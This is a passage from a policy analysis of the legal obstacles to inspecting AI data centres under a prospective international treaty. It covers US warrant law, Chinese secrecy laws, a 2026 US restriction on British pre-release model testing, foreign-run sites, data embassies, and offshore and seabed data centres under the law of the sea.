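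Daley thinks better technology may not resolve this conflict. Every measure that gives one side more assurance can also expose something valuable, and AI tools make it easier to work out secrets from scraps of information. If the inspected state responds by showing less, the inspectors have more doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand more access.

Governments have failed to settle this kind of conflict before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the result of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

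Inspectors could accept some doubt about a closed room more easily if they knew the most computing it could do. Suppose an army refuses to let anyone into one hall of a data centre but allows a sealed meter on its power supply. If the hall never draws more than 2 megawatts, it can run at most about 2,900 H100s at full power, even if every watt goes to the chips. Those chips would need about four days for a run of 10²⁴ operations and more than a year for one a hundred times larger. The inspectors would know this even if the army kept the hall's contents secret. They would have to adjust the estimate for newer chips, which do more with the same power, and the meter would have to be in place long before anyone became suspicious.

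## Private owners, domestic courts and foreign operators

Companies own most large AI data centres, so a government that wants to honour an inspection treaty may still have to overcome objections from an owner with rights under domestic law. If a foreign company runs the building, or a foreign government keeps its data there, a second state may also have a say.

### American owners and the Fourth Amendment

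The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look round the back rooms of a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned him away because he had no warrant, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Barlow had the right to do so. But the Court also held that to get a warrant for a routine inspection, officials need no evidence of wrongdoing and only have to show that they picked the business under a neutral plan.

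A treaty cannot remove this protection. American courts have treated that as settled since *Reid v. Covert* (1957), when the Supreme Court ruled that an agreement with Britain could not justify trying an American civilian by court martial.

Congress worked within these limits when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which is probably the best guide to what an American law on AI inspections would look like. Under the Act, the government must first ask for consent from the owner or operator, who may withhold it "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, the government can apply to a magistrate judge for a warrant, and the judge normally hears only the government's side.

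For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government's sworn statement covers the required points. These include that the convention is in force, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. Many plants can face only one routine inspection a year.

A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. If Norway suspected an American warehouse, Washington would have to give the judge Norway's evidence, which Norway might be reluctant to share if it came from a spy. The convention itself does not require Norway to prove anything before the inspectors set out.

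If Congress copied these rules for AI, inspectors who wanted to count chips at a declared data centre in Texas would probably get a warrant quickly. A warrant for a challenge inspection would be much less certain. Suppose a network monitors 1,000 data centres, and the operators of two are cheating. If it flags both and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 12 sites will be flagged, and only one in six of those will be in violation. The Supreme Court has refused to express probable cause as a percentage, so it is hard to predict whether a judge would issue a warrant on those odds.

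Under the law that Congress passed to implement the IAEA's Additional Protocol, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, a court can issue a warrant when an American owner refuses complementary access. The warrant can rest on probable cause or on a "general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria". An automatic trigger for inspections might well count as such a plan if negotiators had fixed it years earlier and it applied to every data centre alike. Treaty drafters would therefore do better to call visits under such a trigger routine inspections than challenge inspections.

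The 1998 Act also excludes research data, prices, sales and personnel records from inspection unless the convention requires their inspection. If an AI law had the same exception, inspectors could insist on seeing job logs and training code that the treaty listed by name. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the inspectorate choose its methods later, so an American company could argue that the treaty itself had never required its research data.

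Under the Act, no sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A similar rule for AI might stop inspectors from taking a suspicious chip or a copy of the logs back to their headquarters. The inspectorate would then need a laboratory in the United States, and other governments would have to trust work done there.

Companies can also sue the US government if an OPCW inspector takes their property, such as a chemical recipe. Under a similar rule for AI inspections, a company could claim billions of dollars for stolen model weights, which would give the US Treasury its own reason to want narrow inspections.

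Inspectors may not know whom to ask for consent. One company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent all the servers to train a model. The Act refers to "the owner or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge", without ranking them. In ordinary criminal cases, a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home, and a court might apply the same rule to a customer's locked room in a shared data centre.

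Congress could avoid much of this by licensing large data centres and making inspections a condition of the licence, as it does for nuclear power stations. It could not simply declare that AI companies need no warrant protection. The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels.

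Passing any such law takes time. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Act until October 1998, and inspections of private American plants began in 2000. Companies in other countries had been receiving inspectors for most of that time. The Additional Protocol took even longer. The Senate approved it in 2004, six years after the United States signed it, and Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006.

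### When the president can say no

In the United States, the president can refuse a chemical weapons inspection at any facility, even with the owner's consent and a warrant. The U.S. Code requires him to determine only that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception and does not allow members to opt out of its articles, so a refusal would be lawful under American law but would breach the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used this power, perhaps because no state has requested a challenge inspection.

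The Act also lets the president consider a risk to the country's "economic well-being", as well as its security, when deciding whether to object to an individual inspector. No court can review his decision. A similar provision in an AI law would make it easy to reject any engineer who might one day work for a foreign competitor.

Such a refusal does not breach the Additional Protocol, because the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance. Under the U.S. Code, the United States will not declare these activities. The US State Department pointed out that the exclusion also covers associated places and information. Congress went further in the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, which bars any declaration or inspection of current or former Defense and Energy Department sites of direct national security significance.

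An exclusion of this kind would leave a large gap in an AI treaty. The Energy Department's El Capitan supercomputer has about 44,000 processors and stands in a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Commercial data centres might qualify too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use the Mythos model in cyber operations. If a spy agency runs a model in a commercial building, the government could call the whole building a place associated with national security.

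A cap on the number of exempt chips would limit the damage, provided the treaty's limit on training was high. At the faster speed assumed earlier, 5,000 exempt H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, but would need more than seven months for a run of 10²⁶.

### Chinese secrecy laws

In China the owner would be much less of an obstacle. The Communist Party controls the courts, and a company could hardly resist a decision by the central government. But secrecy laws could make it a crime for the company's staff to help an inspector.

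China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers economic and technological matters as well as defence, and officials at many levels can classify information under it. An agency that opposed an inspection could probably find grounds to classify a data centre's customer list. Anyone who illegally gives state secrets to foreigners can face life in prison.

The Data Security Law of 2021 bans people in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. It is doubtful that an international inspectorate would count as either. But the law also requires a security review before companies send "important data" abroad, and the regulator's rules allow 45 working days for it. An inspectorate that wanted to study job logs at its headquarters could wait nine weeks for them.

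In 2023 China also widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover any documents or data that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not classified. Earlier that year, police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. A treaty would probably protect a foreign inspector from arrest, but it would not protect a Chinese technician who printed out a log for her unless it also required China to protect people who cooperate. Without that protection, a sensible technician would ask for written permission before answering even a simple question.

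The central government can still let inspectors in despite these laws. For more than a decade, China cited state secrets when it refused to let the US audit regulator inspect Chinese accounting firms. In 2020 Congress passed a law that put about 200 Chinese companies at risk of losing their American stock market listings. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and within weeks American inspectors were reading the firms' files in Hong Kong. In December the regulator said it had received complete access for the first time.

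China has also received hundreds of OPCW inspections, and in 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Inspecting AI companies would be more sensitive than inspecting chemical plants or accounting firms. An AI treaty with China should name the Chinese secrecy laws it overrides, so that a provincial official could not use one to block a visit Beijing had approved.

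### The American block on British testing

The opposite problem arose in the United States in 2026, when the government intervened after companies had been willing to let foreign officials examine their models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can usually do this over a network connection, without sending anyone to a data centre.

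In June, the US government imposed the first restrictions, blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. According to Chatham House, the European Union had just been offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and lost it within days. The US government then reversed its decision.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, which quotes his letter, describes this as the first Anthropic model the institute had missed.

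Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

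A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with de Zoete's letter, which says the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps US officials had finished with Astra first, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request or for its own reasons.

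The block did not last. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Google example does not show that those two companies had resumed sharing.

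NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that testing would go ahead.

In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage calls the omission a worrying precedent and points out that the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". He is right that a legal duty to submit models would be firmer than a voluntary agreement, but Washington could still forbid the companies to comply with a British law, and they could then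 stop selling the model in Britain.

A treaty would give an inspectorate a right that the British institute never had, and a formal American ban would violate the treaty. An informal request from the government would be harder to deal with. AI companies depend on their government for contracts, export licences and permits, so a phone call may be enough to make a data centre's managers slow and unhelpful. The inspectors would find missing records and absent staff, but would have no order to show as proof of obstruction.

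The June directive points to a more basic legal problem for an international inspectorate, most of whose staff would be foreign nationals. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A Kenyan inspector reading training code in Texas could therefore put the company in breach of US law, even if the US government had invited her. The law implementing the treaty would have to exempt inspectors from these rules.

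Other governments may also doubt that a national testing body is neutral. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that both the British and American institutes have moved from "safety" towards "security". If Washington sees a close ally's institute as a possible security risk, it is unlikely to be less worried about a team with Chinese members.

### Data centres that a foreign company runs

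When an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, the managers answer to a head office that must obey American law. Richardson and colleagues reported a 48% American share by value, but that figure depends on how they found and counted the projects, so it is uncertain how common such arrangements are.

The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They reviewed every entry by hand and searched again when the tool found nothing. They found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Richardson and colleagues call the result a sample rather than a census. The wording of the question may have favoured projects that governments announced with well-known partners, many of which are American.

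The paper counts a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. The difference matters for inspections because a cloud company that rents space in someone else's building holds the job logs but may not control access to the building.

Known domestic operators ran only 11% of the total by value. The paper adds the American and Chinese figures to get a foreign share of about 53%. This slightly overstates foreign control, because the Chinese figure includes Chinese companies' data centres in China. Identifying the missing operators could make foreign control look larger or smaller. If the paper had counted only investment with a known operator, the American share would have been about 75%.

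The paper also estimates how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim some authority over:

share in the US + share elsewhere × American operators' share of it = 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 76%.

This assumes that the sample represents the rest of the world, which is doubtful, especially for China. If a third of the capacity outside the United States were in China, and American companies ran none of that third, the total would be about 69%. Even at this lower figure, the US government's support would matter far more to an inspectorate than any other government's.

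Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American prosecutors can order an American cloud company to hand over data that it controls, wherever it stores them. But if the company runs a data centre in Malaysia and keeps its logs in Seattle, inspectors whom Malaysia admits may be able to count the chips but examine nothing else, because the local technicians don't have the passwords. Head office might also be able to delete records remotely during the inspection.

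The two governments' orders can conflict. Malaysia might require the manager to show inspectors how the chips are connected, while the United States forbids her to reveal this to foreigners. In other cases, the host state forbids disclosure. EU data protection law, for example, does not recognise a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data unless the order is based on an international agreement. An AI treaty could serve as that agreement, but only between states that have joined it.

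Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it has done since the CLOUD Act. They also suggest that operators could keep records and check AI companies' promises about computing use. Such monitoring seems useful as a supplement to inspection, especially where the host has refused to join a treaty. But China would have little reason to trust evidence that an American company had collected on the US government's orders.

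### Data embassies

Sometimes the second state is a customer that has asked the host for legal protection. A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host treats as protected on behalf of a foreign state. The idea comes from diplomatic law, under which an embassy's premises are inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter without permission.

Estonia set up the first data embassy. It borders Russia and suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, so it wanted copies of important state records, such as its land and population registers, outside the country. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg, which provides space in a government-run data centre. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent, although the area is not an embassy in the usual sense and no diplomats work there.

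Bahrain took a different approach in a 2018 law. Customers from countries on the Bahraini government's approved list can store data in Bahraini data centres under their own country's law and the authority of its courts. The law protects the data rather than the building, so inspectors with Bahrain's permission could probably enter and count the chips, but they might need consent from a customer's country to read that customer's files.

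Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that combines these approaches in three types of hub. In the first, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, with privileges and immunities set by agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the second, a company would run a data centre under a foreign state's law and with that state's agreement. The third, which resembles Bahrain's system, would apply foreign law to customers' content in an otherwise ordinary data centre.

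Estonia's area holds backup copies and would be of little interest to an AI inspectorate. A large Saudi hub for a foreign government could hold enough chips to train a frontier model, and inviolability might then keep inspectors out. International inspectors would probably need the foreign government's consent in practice, even though a rule against the host state's officials does not obviously cover them. The host could not force entry for them, and under the diplomatic model it would have to protect the premises from intruders.

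Whether they had a right to that consent would depend on which governments had joined the AI treaty.

| Host state | Foreign government using the site | Inspectors' position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member | Member | The foreign government must let them in, and the host must let them reach the site |
| Member | Not a member | The host owes them access but has promised the foreign government to keep people out |
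| Not a member | Member | The foreign government must cooperate, but the host can refuse visas |
| Not a member | Not a member | No right of entry |

If the host has joined the AI treaty and the foreign government has not, the foreign government could still insist on inviolability, and the host would have to break either the treaty or the data embassy agreement. A binding Security Council order would override the data embassy agreement, but a permanent member could veto it.

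Preventing the conflict would be much easier than resolving it. An AI treaty could forbid members to grant inviolability to any site above a certain computing capacity, and new data embassy agreements could include an exception for inspectors. Existing agreements would need amendments, which the foreign government could refuse. Adding one clause to the Saudi draft law would be easy before governments sign leases under it.

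### Two ways to divide consent

The Chemical Weapons Convention already divides duties between a host state and another state with a facility on the host's territory. If Japan had a chemical facility in Malaysia and both were members, Japan would count as the inspected state. It would negotiate managed access and answer the inspectors' questions. Malaysia would have to help the inspectors reach the facility and support their work.

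The convention also covers cases in which only one of the two states has joined. If Malaysia were outside the convention, Japan would have to take all necessary measures to get the inspectors in, including persuading Malaysia to accept them. If Malaysia had joined and Japan had not, Malaysia would have to take all necessary measures itself. A state that failed would have to show that it had tried. This is the most useful rule available for data embassies, because the host could not use its promise of inviolability as a reason to do nothing. But the duty is only to try, so a determined foreign government could still keep the inspectors out.

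The convention's definitions work well for a military base, which clearly belongs to a state, but they would fit AI data centres less well. A data centre that an American company runs in Malaysia for private customers does not belong to the United States, so under these rules Malaysia would be both host and inspected state. That may be right for counting chips. For a ban on certain training runs, it would let the United States deny responsibility for what American companies did in Malaysia, unless the treaty also made each state responsible for the companies based in its territory.

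The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how inspectors can gain access to countries that are not parties to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 December 1987 and agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Some of the American missiles were at bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The United States had agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit these bases, but none of the five host countries had signed the treaty, so the inspectors could not enter those countries on American authority alone.

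Three days later, the United States and the five countries signed a separate agreement in Brussels, in which the five consented to Soviet inspections on their territory. The five also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union. Moscow made a similar agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it kept its own missiles. Britain also had to change its law, and in 1988 Parliament passed an act giving the inspectors legal immunities. That summer, Soviet inspectors visited the American cruise missile base at Greenham Common in Berkshire.

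Each government kept responsibility for what it controlled. The United States escorted the inspectors on its bases and was accountable for the missiles, while Britain let the team into the country. Because Britain had consented in advance, the Soviet Union needed to give only 16 hours' notice before a short-notice team landed. The treaty also spread the burden among the host countries by allowing no more than half of the Soviet Union's annual short-notice inspections, initially 20, to take place in any one country.

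A similar arrangement would suit an agreement between the United States and China that covered their companies' data centres abroad. Malaysia, for example, could accept inspections of American-run sites without joining the treaty or opening its other data centres. It might ask for something in return, such as a promise that inspectors would not share what they learned about Malaysian customers. In 1987 the five European governments wanted the missile treaty to succeed and were already American allies. Many countries that host data centres today would have less reason to help, and some would fear losing investment to a neighbour that refused inspectors.

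There would also be many more agreements to negotiate. In the sample that Richardson and colleagues collected, 26 countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, and five more had both. The United States might therefore need consent from at least 31 host countries, compared with five in 1987. It could start with the few that have the largest data centres, but companies could then build new ones in countries that had not signed. A chip exporter could reduce this risk by refusing to supply countries without an agreement.

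## Data centres at sea, on the seabed and in orbit

Inspectors need the host state's permission to visit a data centre on land, but for a floating one they may instead need permission from the state that registered it as a ship. Towing it a few miles can change which state's permission they need.

Companies put data centres in the sea mainly because seawater cools the chips cheaply and land and grid connections are scarce ashore. Those operating today are close to the coast, where the ordinary rule of territorial consent applies. Data centres in the open ocean would be much harder to inspect, but nobody has yet built one on a large scale.

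### What companies have built and what they plan

An underwater data centre about 10 km off Shanghai began full commercial operation in May 2026, beside the wind farm that supplies most of its power. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) put its first phase at 2.3 megawatts, and in June Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reported that work on the second phase had yet to begin. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) gives the planned capacity as 24 megawatts, which other reports incorrectly give as the present size.

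On the assumptions used earlier, 2.3 megawatts could run at most about 3,300 H100s, which would reach the draft AI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days. With 24 megawatts, reaching the limit would take about eight hours. According to Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026), the servers already help to develop Chinese language models, so an AI treaty would need to cover the site.

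An operator may also be able to move computing work elsewhere before inspectors reach the site. In a test in May, China Telecom sent computing jobs from Lingang, the Shanghai district that hosts the project, to a centre more than 4,000 km away in Xinjiang. Caixin Global reported that the transfer cut the power load at the Shanghai end by 75%, though such transfers remain largely experimental.

The table shows how far other projects have got. It draws on Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*, Kshetri's *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* and Chernicoff's *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (2026).

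| Project | Design | Stage in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hainan, China | Sealed modules on the seabed | In commercial use |
| Yokohama, Japan | Containers on a floating platform at a pier | Trial until about March 2027 |
| Keppel, Singapore | Four-storey floating building | Under construction, due to open in 2028 |
| Aikido, United States | Floating wind turbine with 10–12 megawatts of computing | Small test planned in Norway, commercial site off Britain planned for 2028 |
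| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Hitachi, Japan | Converted second-hand ships | Under study, possible from 2027 |
| Ulsan, South Korea | Underwater centre for more than 100,000 servers | Planning |
| Samsung Heavy Industries with Mousterian, and Seatrium | Large floating data centres | Designs |
| Panthalassa, United States | Self-propelled, wave-powered nodes | Pilot factory funded |

The Yokohama trial probably began on 25 March 2026. Kshetri says 2025, but Data Center Frontier gives that exact date and cites the shipping company involved.

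The offshore designs Chernicoff covers range from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. Thirty megawatts could power at most about 43,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in under seven hours. If shipyards ever build such barges in series, an inspectorate would have to take floating data centres seriously.

Panthalassa's nodes are the only data centres in the table meant to roam the open ocean. Each would make electricity from waves, run AI models on board and send the answers back by satellite. In May 2026 the company announced a $140 million funding round led by the investor Peter Thiel. Data Center Frontier expects the nodes to suit running finished models much better than training new ones, because satellites are a poor substitute for the fast links that training needs. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limited only training would therefore have little to check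 on the nodes.

### Del Complex's barge

In October 2023 a company called Del Complex announced a barge that would operate in international waters with 10,000 H100 chips, its own security force and the status of a "sovereign nation state". The company presented the barge as a way to escape President Biden's new executive order on AI, which required developers to report the training of powerful models. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* quoted a price of $30,000 per chip, so the chips alone would have cost $300 million.

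Nobody built the barge, and the project was almost certainly satire. Vice found that Del Complex, which called itself an "alternate reality corporation", was not a real AI company. Del Complex sold digital collectibles and clothing, and its website contained AI-generated pictures with garbled text. When Vice asked about the project, the artist and software developer Sterling Crispin agreed to answer only in character. Techopedia traced the pictures of the barge to photographs of the *Estrella del Mar III*, a floating power plant in the Dominican Republic.

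Several news sites nevertheless reported the barge as real. McDonough Monroy, a researcher in maritime law at Ghent University, also took the announcement at face value, but his analysis would apply to any real attempt. He concludes that such a barge could not become a state. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas, and governments have refused to recognise earlier attempts.

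The best-known attempt to avoid national laws by hosting servers at sea was on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft fort off the English coast that a British family occupied in the 1960s and declared independent. A company named HavenCo began hosting customers' servers there in 2000 but failed within a few years. By then, Britain had widened its territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles, which put Sealand inside British waters.

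### One inspection ship at 5, 50 and 300 miles

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets the rules on who controls what at sea. China has joined the convention, and the United States has not but accepts most of its navigation rules as customary law. The convention divides the sea into zones measured from a baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. Distances below are in nautical miles (1.852 km).

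Suppose a Singaporean company trains AI models off Portugal on a barge that Singapore has registered as a ship. With no inspection treaty in place, Norway sends a civilian government ship to find out what the barge is being used for.

If the barge were in a Portuguese harbour, it would be in internal waters, which lie on the landward side of the baseline. Portugal has the same authority there as on dry land, and foreign ships generally have no right to enter without permission. A commentary published by the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, infers that a coastal state can order even a foreign government ship to leave internal waters immediately. The Yokohama platform is in internal waters. The Shanghai centre probably is too, even though it is more than 5 miles offshore, because China draws its baselines as straight lines between outlying points and islands.

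The barge is five miles from Portugal's baseline, within the territorial sea, which can extend up to 12 miles. The convention's rules for this zone, reproduced in the United Nations' *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, give Portugal sovereignty over the water, the seabed and the air above. Norway therefore needs Portugal's consent to put inspectors on the barge. Norway would not normally need Singapore's consent, because Portuguese law applies to a private foreign ship that stays in Portuguese waters.

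The Norwegian ship has a right of innocent passage, so it may cross the territorial sea without permission as long as it does not threaten Portugal's peace, good order or security. But passage must be "continuous and expeditious", so the ship could sail past the barge on its way somewhere else but could not stop alongside it for an afternoon.

Article 19 lists twelve kinds of activity that make passage no longer innocent, including collecting information "to the prejudice of the defence or security of the coastal State". Norway could argue, perhaps correctly, that a commercial data centre has nothing to do with Portugal's defence. The argument would not help much, because the list also includes survey work, launching aircraft (which would probably rule out a camera drone) and any activity with no direct bearing on passage. Under Article 20, an underwater vehicle sent to look at a seabed module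 would have to travel on the surface.

The crew may still keep a visual lookout and use the radar they need for navigation. Governments go much further in practice. Hutchins, in *Maritime Espionage and the Legal Consequences of the United States Potential Ratification*, observes that state practice on spying close to shore has diverged from the treaty text. An international inspectorate could hardly rely on that practice, since it would have to explain in its reports how it got its evidence.

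If Norway's ship starts to collect information, Article 25 lets Portugal take the necessary steps to stop it. Portugal can also temporarily close a specified area to all foreign ships if its security requires this, but it must announce the closure first. Under Article 30, a coastal state may require a warship to leave its territorial sea immediately if the warship breaks the state's rules on passage and ignores a request to comply.

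Article 30 refers only to warships, and Norway's ship is not one, but Portugal could order it out under Article 25. Portuguese police could not board or arrest it, because government ships on non-commercial service keep their immunity. Under a procedure the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1989, a coastal state that doubts whether a ship's passage is innocent should tell the ship why and give it a short time to explain or correct its conduct. This procedure would give an inspection ship a warning but no closer access to the chips.

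At 50 miles, the barge is in Portugal's exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 miles from the baseline. Articles 56 and 60, in the United Nations' *Exclusive Economic Zone*, give Portugal rights over the zone's fish, minerals and energy, and control of installations there that serve economic purposes. Portugal does not have sovereignty over the water, so Article 19 no longer applies. Portugal cannot order the Norwegian ship out of the zone, and the ship could stay near the barge for weeks.

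How close it could come depends on the barge's legal status. If the barge counts as an installation, Portugal has exclusive jurisdiction over it, including the right to apply immigration law to anyone who boards. Portugal may also declare a safety zone of up to 500 metres around it. If the barge counts as a ship, Singapore decides who boards.

Measuring the barge's activity from outside could also cause a dispute. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Norway could use the temperature of the surrounding water to estimate how heavily the barge's chips were being used. Portugal might call this marine scientific research, over which it has jurisdiction in the zone. Some governments, including China's, also object to foreign military surveillance in their economic zones. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, about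 75 miles south of Hainan, and came close enough to force it to stop. The United States said its ship was exercising freedom of navigation, but China said the ship needed Chinese permission.

At 300 miles, the barge is on the high seas, where no coastal state is in charge. The rules in the United Nations' *High Seas* give a ship's flag state, here Singapore, exclusive jurisdiction over it. Norway's ship can watch the barge from any safe distance but cannot board it without Singapore's consent.

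Article 110 allows a warship, or another authorised government ship, to board a foreign ship without consent if there are reasonable grounds to suspect any of the following:

- piracy;
- the slave trade;
- unauthorised broadcasting;
- that the ship has no nationality;
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the one that wants to board it.

Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not list training an AI model as a ground for boarding a foreign ship on the high seas. The ban on broadcasting covers radio and television programmes meant for the general public, so it would not apply to a chatbot that answers users by satellite. But Article 110 also allows boarding under powers granted by another treaty, so states could agree to let an AI inspectorate board one another's ships without changing the law of the sea.

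Distance would remain a problem even then. At 15 knots, an inspection ship needs 20 minutes to cover 5 miles, a little over three hours for 50 miles and 20 hours for 300. The draft AI treaty allows 24 hours for access to a suspected site, and a 300-mile trip would use up most of that. The draft also suggests a 12-hour limit on the journey from an airport to a declared data centre, which would keep floating ones within about 180 miles of port unless the inspectors had a faster ship or a helicopter.

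### Ships, platforms and sealed modules

The consent Norway needs to board a data centre depends on its design as well as its distance from the coast. The table covers privately owned data centres to which no special treaty applies.

| Facility | 5 miles | 50 miles | 300 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship registered in Singapore | Portugal | Singapore | Singapore |
| Platform fixed to the seabed | Portugal | Portugal | Portugal if it stands on Portugal's continental shelf, otherwise probably Singapore |
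| Sealed module on the seabed | Portugal | Portugal | The same as for a fixed platform |

A coastal state's continental shelf can extend further than its economic zone. Under the United Nations (1982) text, every coastal state has a shelf of up to 200 miles, and can claim more where the edge of the continent lies further out, in most cases up to 350 miles. Article 80 applies the rules on installations in the economic zone to installations on the shelf. Portugal claims a shelf well past 200 miles, so a module on the seabed at 300 miles could need Portugal's permission, while a ship directly above it would not.

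The legal position of a fixed data centre is much less clear beyond every state's continental shelf. McDonough Monroy argues that it would remain under the jurisdiction of the state that put it there, because the convention does not provide for an installation that belongs to nobody. That seems right for a module that a Singaporean company installed under a Singaporean licence. If a company asked no government for permission, states might have to argue about which of them was responsible before any could consent to an inspection.

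It can also be hard to tell a ship from an installation. National Law Review notes that a floating data centre might resemble a vessel, an offshore installation or a mix of the two, and that one without moorings could drift into a state's territorial waters. McDonough Monroy would treat self-propulsion as a sign that a data centre is a ship, and Panthalassa's nodes would meet that test. But under the convention, a flag state also has a duty to ensure that its ships have a master and officers, and it is unclear how it would do so for a node with nobody aboard.

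The hardest case would be a Singapore-flagged barge moored to the seabed 50 miles from Portugal for ten years. Singapore could call it a ship and Portugal could call it an installation, and either could use the disagreement to delay an inspection. An AI treaty could avoid this by including its own definition of a floating data centre and requiring both states to admit the inspectors.

States also disagree about military installations in the economic zone. Article 60 covers all artificial islands, but other structures only if they serve economic purposes or may interfere with the coastal state's rights. According to a second Nippon Foundation commentary, some delegations, particularly African ones, proposed that the coastal state control military structures as well, but their proposals failed. A foreign navy might therefore claim that it could put a sealed data centre on the seabed 50 miles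 from Portugal without Portuguese permission.

The designs also differ in how easily inspectors can enter them. Inspectors can walk through a ship and reach a platform by boat or helicopter, but they may not be able to enter a seabed module at all. Microsoft ran one near Orkney from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers in a sealed vessel filled with dry nitrogen. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land. Opening such a module to count chips would mean lifting it to the surface and interrupting its work, which an operator could reasonably object to for a routine visit.

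The Shanghai design is in between, with power equipment on a steel platform above the water and the servers in a 1,950-tonne cabin below. Inspectors could check the electricity readings on the platform or at the onshore control centre, but it would be better to count the chips before the cabin goes underwater. Builders brought the finished cabin 220 km by sea from Qidong. If the servers were already inside, inspectors could have counted the chips and sealed the door before the voyage. Removing many chips afterwards without anyone noticing would be difficult.

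The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast. Each member may observe what others are doing there, as long as it does not interfere. If it still has doubts, the states concerned must consult and cooperate on further checks, which may include an inspection if they agree to one. A similar arrangement for AI data centres, with a right to observe but entry only by consent, would be fairly easy to negotiate, but an observer outside a steel cylinder could not see what the chips inside were training.

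### Boarding with the flag state's consent

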